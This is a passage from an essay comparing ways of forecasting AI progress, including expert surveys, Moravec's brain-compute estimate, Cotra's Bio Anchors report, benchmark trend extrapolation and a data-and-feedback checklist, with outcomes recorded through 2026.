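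Analogical reasoning shows how the second premise failed. In 2023 psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that GPT-3 did as well as students, or better, on most of their analogy puzzles. Melanie Mitchell, who had given Hanson the 5% estimate, later showed with Martha Lewis that GPT models did much worse when the puzzles used a rearranged alphabet, while people could still solve them. The ability was therefore less reliable than the first scores suggested. But GPT-3 had learned what it could do by predicting text, without anyone building an analogy module.

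Vision and language came together in a similar way. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw in 2012 was an integrated system that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true of the video and 7.9% as describing something important in it. Hanson thought this was good for such a hard problem. Ten years later, Flamingo could answer open-ended questions about pictures and videos, mainly because DeepMind already had a strong language model to connect to a vision network.

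The assumption of a steady pace was also doubtful. In the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, 67% of respondents said progress in their field was speeding up. The survey also included a similar question, and the same calculation gave a median of 36 years from 2020. Answers from people with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, while answers from the eight people with at least twenty years implied 142. Newcomers may have overestimated progress, or the veterans may have been averaging in a slow period that had ended.

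When asked for a date, researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, but their estimates of progress implied centuries. This gap was puzzling at the time, and *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) listed nine possible reasons for it. One was that researchers expected a few fast-growing subfields to produce the whole range of skills. Language models later did something close to this for work on a computer.

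The poll was more accurate about which fields were progressing fastest than about when they would reach human level. Language was the fastest of the fields that had not already passed human level, and grasping was among the slowest. People who had spent twenty years on a problem could apparently tell whether it was progressing, even though extrapolating from their answers gave absurd dates.

### Matching the brain's computing power

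Moravec started from the retina, because biologists understood it well enough to say what it computes. It reports on a million regions of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections of edges and movement. A robot vision program needed a few hundred instructions for each, so the retina was worth over 1,000 MIPS (a MIPS is a million instructions per second). From this *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* puts a gram of brain tissue at about 50,000 MIPS. A human brain weighs 1,500 grams:

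50,000 × 1,500 = 75 million MIPS

Moravec rounded this to almost 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. He called it a "risky extrapolation" because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per gram as the retina.

Personal computers in 1999 were about a million times too slow. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, so the gap would close in twenty years if speed doubled every year, or in thirty if it doubled every eighteen months. Moravec therefore expected it to close in two or three decades.

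Moravec was right about the hardware. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, could do about 120 trillion low-precision operations a second. In January 2025 the company began selling a gaming graphics card for about $2,000 that could do just over 100 trillion at ordinary precision. The match is rough because Moravec counted instructions, not arithmetic operations. Hardware reached the lower levels of his scale earlier. The table compares the hardware with the robots he expected.

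| Level | MIPS | Robots due by | Desktop hardware arrived | What robots still lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | About 2003 | Handling most household objects |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2020 | About 2010 | Learning on the job in a home |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2030 | About 2013, on graphics cards | Rehearsing in their own simulation of the house |
| Human | 100 million | 2040 | 2025, on a graphics card | All of these, plus human-level senses and movement |

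Each level of hardware was available before the robot expected to run on it, and none of those robots has fully arrived. Denain and Rivière (2026) still had to begin *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* by asking readers to suppose that robots could do most manual tasks.

Moravec's main mistake was to estimate the computing power needed to run a brain but not the work needed to find out what to run. He thought engineers could improve robots in small steps, as evolution had improved animals, without needing great theories. But a fast computer can't do anything useful with an untrained network, and training takes examples as well as computation.

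The brain's total computing power is not a firm minimum for any single ability. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence estimated that a leading language model uses perhaps 400 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, that would be 20 trillion operations a second, a fifth of Moravec's figure for the brain, yet such models prove theorems that mathematicians could not.

### Cotra's report

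In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report usually called Bio Anchors. It filled the largest gap in Moravec's method by estimating the computation needed for training. Cotra made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. One guess was based on the computation a brain does over a human lifetime, and another on the computation done by all the brains in evolutionary history. She weighted the guesses, estimated how fast the available computation would grow, and worked out when there would be enough to train such an AI. The middle of her range was around 2050.

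According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of the report, the strange-looking anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The largest error was underestimating how fast better methods would make computation more efficient. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, but the research group Epoch AI later measured about 200%. With hardware growth included, "effective" computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 she expected.

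At a steady growth rate of 3.6 times a year, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years, compared with about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. An updated version of the model gives a date of 2030 when run with Epoch AI's figures.

Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of ImageNet networks, in which the computation needed for the same performance halved every sixteen months. She assumed even slower progress, partly because she thought progress would be faster on such a narrow, well-defined problem than on a general one. Progress on language models was faster, because they still had plenty of room for efficiency gains, while most of the easy gains on the old vision task had already been made. She had said that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had researched least.

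In 2022, Ajeya Cotra revised her own date for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to bring about the other changes. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of her model, which included AI speeding up its own development, moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Critics disagree about how much credit the report deserves. The blogger nostalgebraist warned that a complicated-looking model really depended on one or two numbers, such as the estimate for better methods. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computation needed for general AI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* had accepted most of the specific complaints about the method but defended it for a more modest purpose, which seems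 the right use for it. If the available computation is nowhere near even the low estimates, general AI is unlikely soon, and if it is passing through the middle of the range, nobody should be confident that general AI is far off.

Neither Moravec's estimate nor Cotra's helps much in predicting the order in which machines would gain abilities, because each gives the total computation for a whole mind, without separate figures for tasks such as folding shirts and proving theorems. Cotra also assumed that one large network would learn everything. Her report therefore did well on the question that had divided researchers around 2000, whether someone would have to build the parts separately and join them, but it could not predict that robots' manual skills would lag so far behind.

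### Asking the experts

In October 2023 AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2016 survey, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that they gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2022 survey, of 738 researchers, had put that date at 2060, only one year from the 2016 forecast. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the respondents seem to have reacted to the news much as everyone else did.

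The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the news did. In the 2023 survey, taken in a single month, respondents gave a date of about 2047 for machines being able to do every *task* but 2116 for every *occupation*, though an occupation is made of tasks. As in 2016, people who had to name years expected human-level machines sooner (in 17 years) than people who had to give probabilities (in 34). The survey also repeated Hanson's question about progress in each person's own field, and this time the median answer implied only 19 years, or a date of roughly 2042.

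Survey respondents did no better at predicting the order in which AI would reach milestones. In 2023 they still expected robots to fold laundry within ten years, and expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem and prove publishable theorems later than that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers whose median date for an AI solving an open problem of that kind was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 28 years before that.

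Forecasts are easier to check when a panel answers questions regularly. Every month since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has questioned several hundred specialists, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of forecasting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That forecast was consistent with what happened in September 2026, but hardly anyone reading it would have prepared for such a result within a year.

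*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which the panel forecast how long a software task the best model could finish 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The same experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, with a median date of 2050 if that happened.

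That definition of general intelligence covers only non-physical work. In 2000 Moravec expected general machines to have bodies, and in 2023 AI Impacts still asked about every task, including physical ones. Part of the difference between any two headline dates may therefore come from whether the forecasts include physical work.

Todd's review found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months. But progress was unusually fast in this period, so the leaders' record doesn't show that optimists, such as Moravec in 1978, are better forecasters in general.

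Surveys are still useful as records. If the same people answer the same question every year, changes in their answers show what surprised them. A predicted date for something as broad as "every task" seems to carry very little information, and anyone who quotes one should say how the survey worded the question.

### Extending a measured trend

The fourth method is to graph past scores and continue the line. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, entered a forecasting survey run by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI helped score the results a year later.

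| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
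| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts are good by the standards of the field, at least for the benchmarks. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% around the time people were answering. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters got hacking wrong partly because they did not extend the existing trend and because some expected companies not to disclose high scores.

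*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, also relied heavily on trends. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. Scores on the software-bug benchmark were well behind the forecast, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead.

A trend forecast depends on the growth rate the forecaster chooses. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon, a compromise between the older growth rate and the faster recent one. By March she expected more than 100 hours. During 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates for superhuman coding later, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked with them. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead writer, moved his date for fully automated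 coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added company revenue and measures of how much AI speeds up its own development, so the forecast no longer relied on time horizons alone.

The deeper limit is that a trend covers only the quantity being measured. The winning time for 100 metres at the humanoid robot games fell sharply between 2025 and 2026, but extending that trend would not have shown how well robots make beds. Cotra made this kind of mistake about better methods when she applied a rate from image recognition to general AI.

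Trends carry over from one task to another when one cause drives several scores. Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks above tend to rise together, which makes sense if a single general model takes all the tests. The robot arm in Apple's experiment also improved when the language model controlling it did, but only on jobs that planning could solve. A forecaster who uses the software trend to predict progress on laundry needs a reason to think that the same thing is holding both back.

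### Asking what a machine can learn from

In the fifth method, the forecaster asks of each task whether many recorded examples exist, whether a simulator can supply practice, and whether a program can check the answer. If so, the forecaster expects AI to gain the ability early, however hard people find the task. This method applies the data-and-feedback explanation to forecasting. It fits mathematics, running and laundry well, but people worked it out largely from those cases, so other cases would be a fairer test.

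In January 2026 Cotra made ten forecasts, two in each of five areas, and she scored them in August. She had given about an 80% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad, and the same chance to one organising a birthday party for about twenty children. Several systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July. According to Planned Obsolescence, every component needed to organise the party seems to be there, but no clear case of an AI doing the whole job had turned up. An AI-organised wedding for 100 guests, which she had given a 20% chance, was still far off.

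A checklist of examples, practice and answers would have put the Olympiad first, because it has thousands of past problems and a definite mark scheme. A party has guests who don't reply, and nobody can run it a thousand times to see which invitation works best. Mathematics came in well ahead of Cotra's forecasts, game playing and game design a bit ahead, and video and logistics roughly on schedule. This is only moderate support, because "ahead" means ahead of what one person expected, and Cotra points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which already favours machines.

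Games are a harder case for the checklist. A computer game is its own simulator and a win is easy to check, so an AI should master one quickly. In June Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But on Slay the Spire 2, agents using software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher level. Cotra's rules barred special training on the game, so the agents had not had the unlimited practice that a simulator allows. The checklist is better at forecasting what a laboratory could train an AI to do than what a general model will do without that training.

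Forecasting itself is another new case. Years of past questions with known outcomes exist, so a program can check a model's answers. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear how they do on conditional questions, such as how a particular winner would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one side wins, so nobody can observe what would have happened if the other side had won, and the method implies that progress on these questions should be slower. If AI turns out to be just as good at them straight away, that would count against the method.

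The checklist would have helped with the hacking puzzles that forecasters underrated, because a captured password proves success. But it would have raised their forecasts for software bugs, which were already too high. It would also have led them to expect elementary vision to be easy for AI, because pictures are plentiful, and that would have been wrong.

The method has two limits that are more serious than any single wrong forecast. It gives an order but no dates, and it requires knowing how machines will learn. In 2000 the web was already large, but Moravec thought collecting everyday knowledge would take thousands of programmers and a fleet of robots, and hardly anyone filling in a checklist would have listed web pages as a source of common sense. Someone filling one in today could be missing an equally large source.

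For robots, the method at least replaces the question with one that is easier to answer by observation. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the speed of future advances depends on the availability of good training data, and on combining it with simulation and knowledge of the physical world. Outsiders can count the hours of handling that companies have recorded, and check whether the recordings include touch, much more easily than they can guess the year in which a robot will tie a shoelace.

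### Preparing without predicting

Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox can forecast anything and would rather give up predicting capabilities altogether. In his essay for AI as Normal Technology, he argues that even breakthrough technologies spread slowly. Electric power, for example, took forty years to replace steam in factories. He concludes that societies have time to react and should get better at adapting to technology that has clearly arrived. His example is driverless cars, which Waymo was testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago, though politicians are only now thinking about the drivers who may lose their work.

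But this example itself contains a forecast. Narayanan writes that there was "little reason to doubt" that driverless cars would one day be viable, yet many people did doubt it, including Levy and Murnane a few years earlier. A government that set aside money to retrain truck drivers but not plumbers would have been relying on a prediction about which job machines would learn first. Narayanan also helped launch the LEAP panel, so he evidently thinks forecasts are worth collecting, even if he wouldn't base policy on them.

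His argument about dates is stronger. Most of the errors in this record are in timing, and nearly all plans that depended on an exact year would have failed. Todd notes that large effects on economic output and employment had not appeared by October 2026, as most forecasters expected.

But the time available for adapting varies widely. Self-driving cars took thirteen years to go from the Urban Challenge to a public service in one city, while open-ended text generation took about three years to go from GPT-3 to everyday use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Denain and Rivière point out that companies can copy software but have to manufacture robots, so Narayanan's advice suits robots much better than software. Anyone who waited to prepare until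 hacking agents had been shown to work would have had about eight months in 2026, the time between the first model finishing the AI Security Institute's simpler test network and the first finishing its hardest one.
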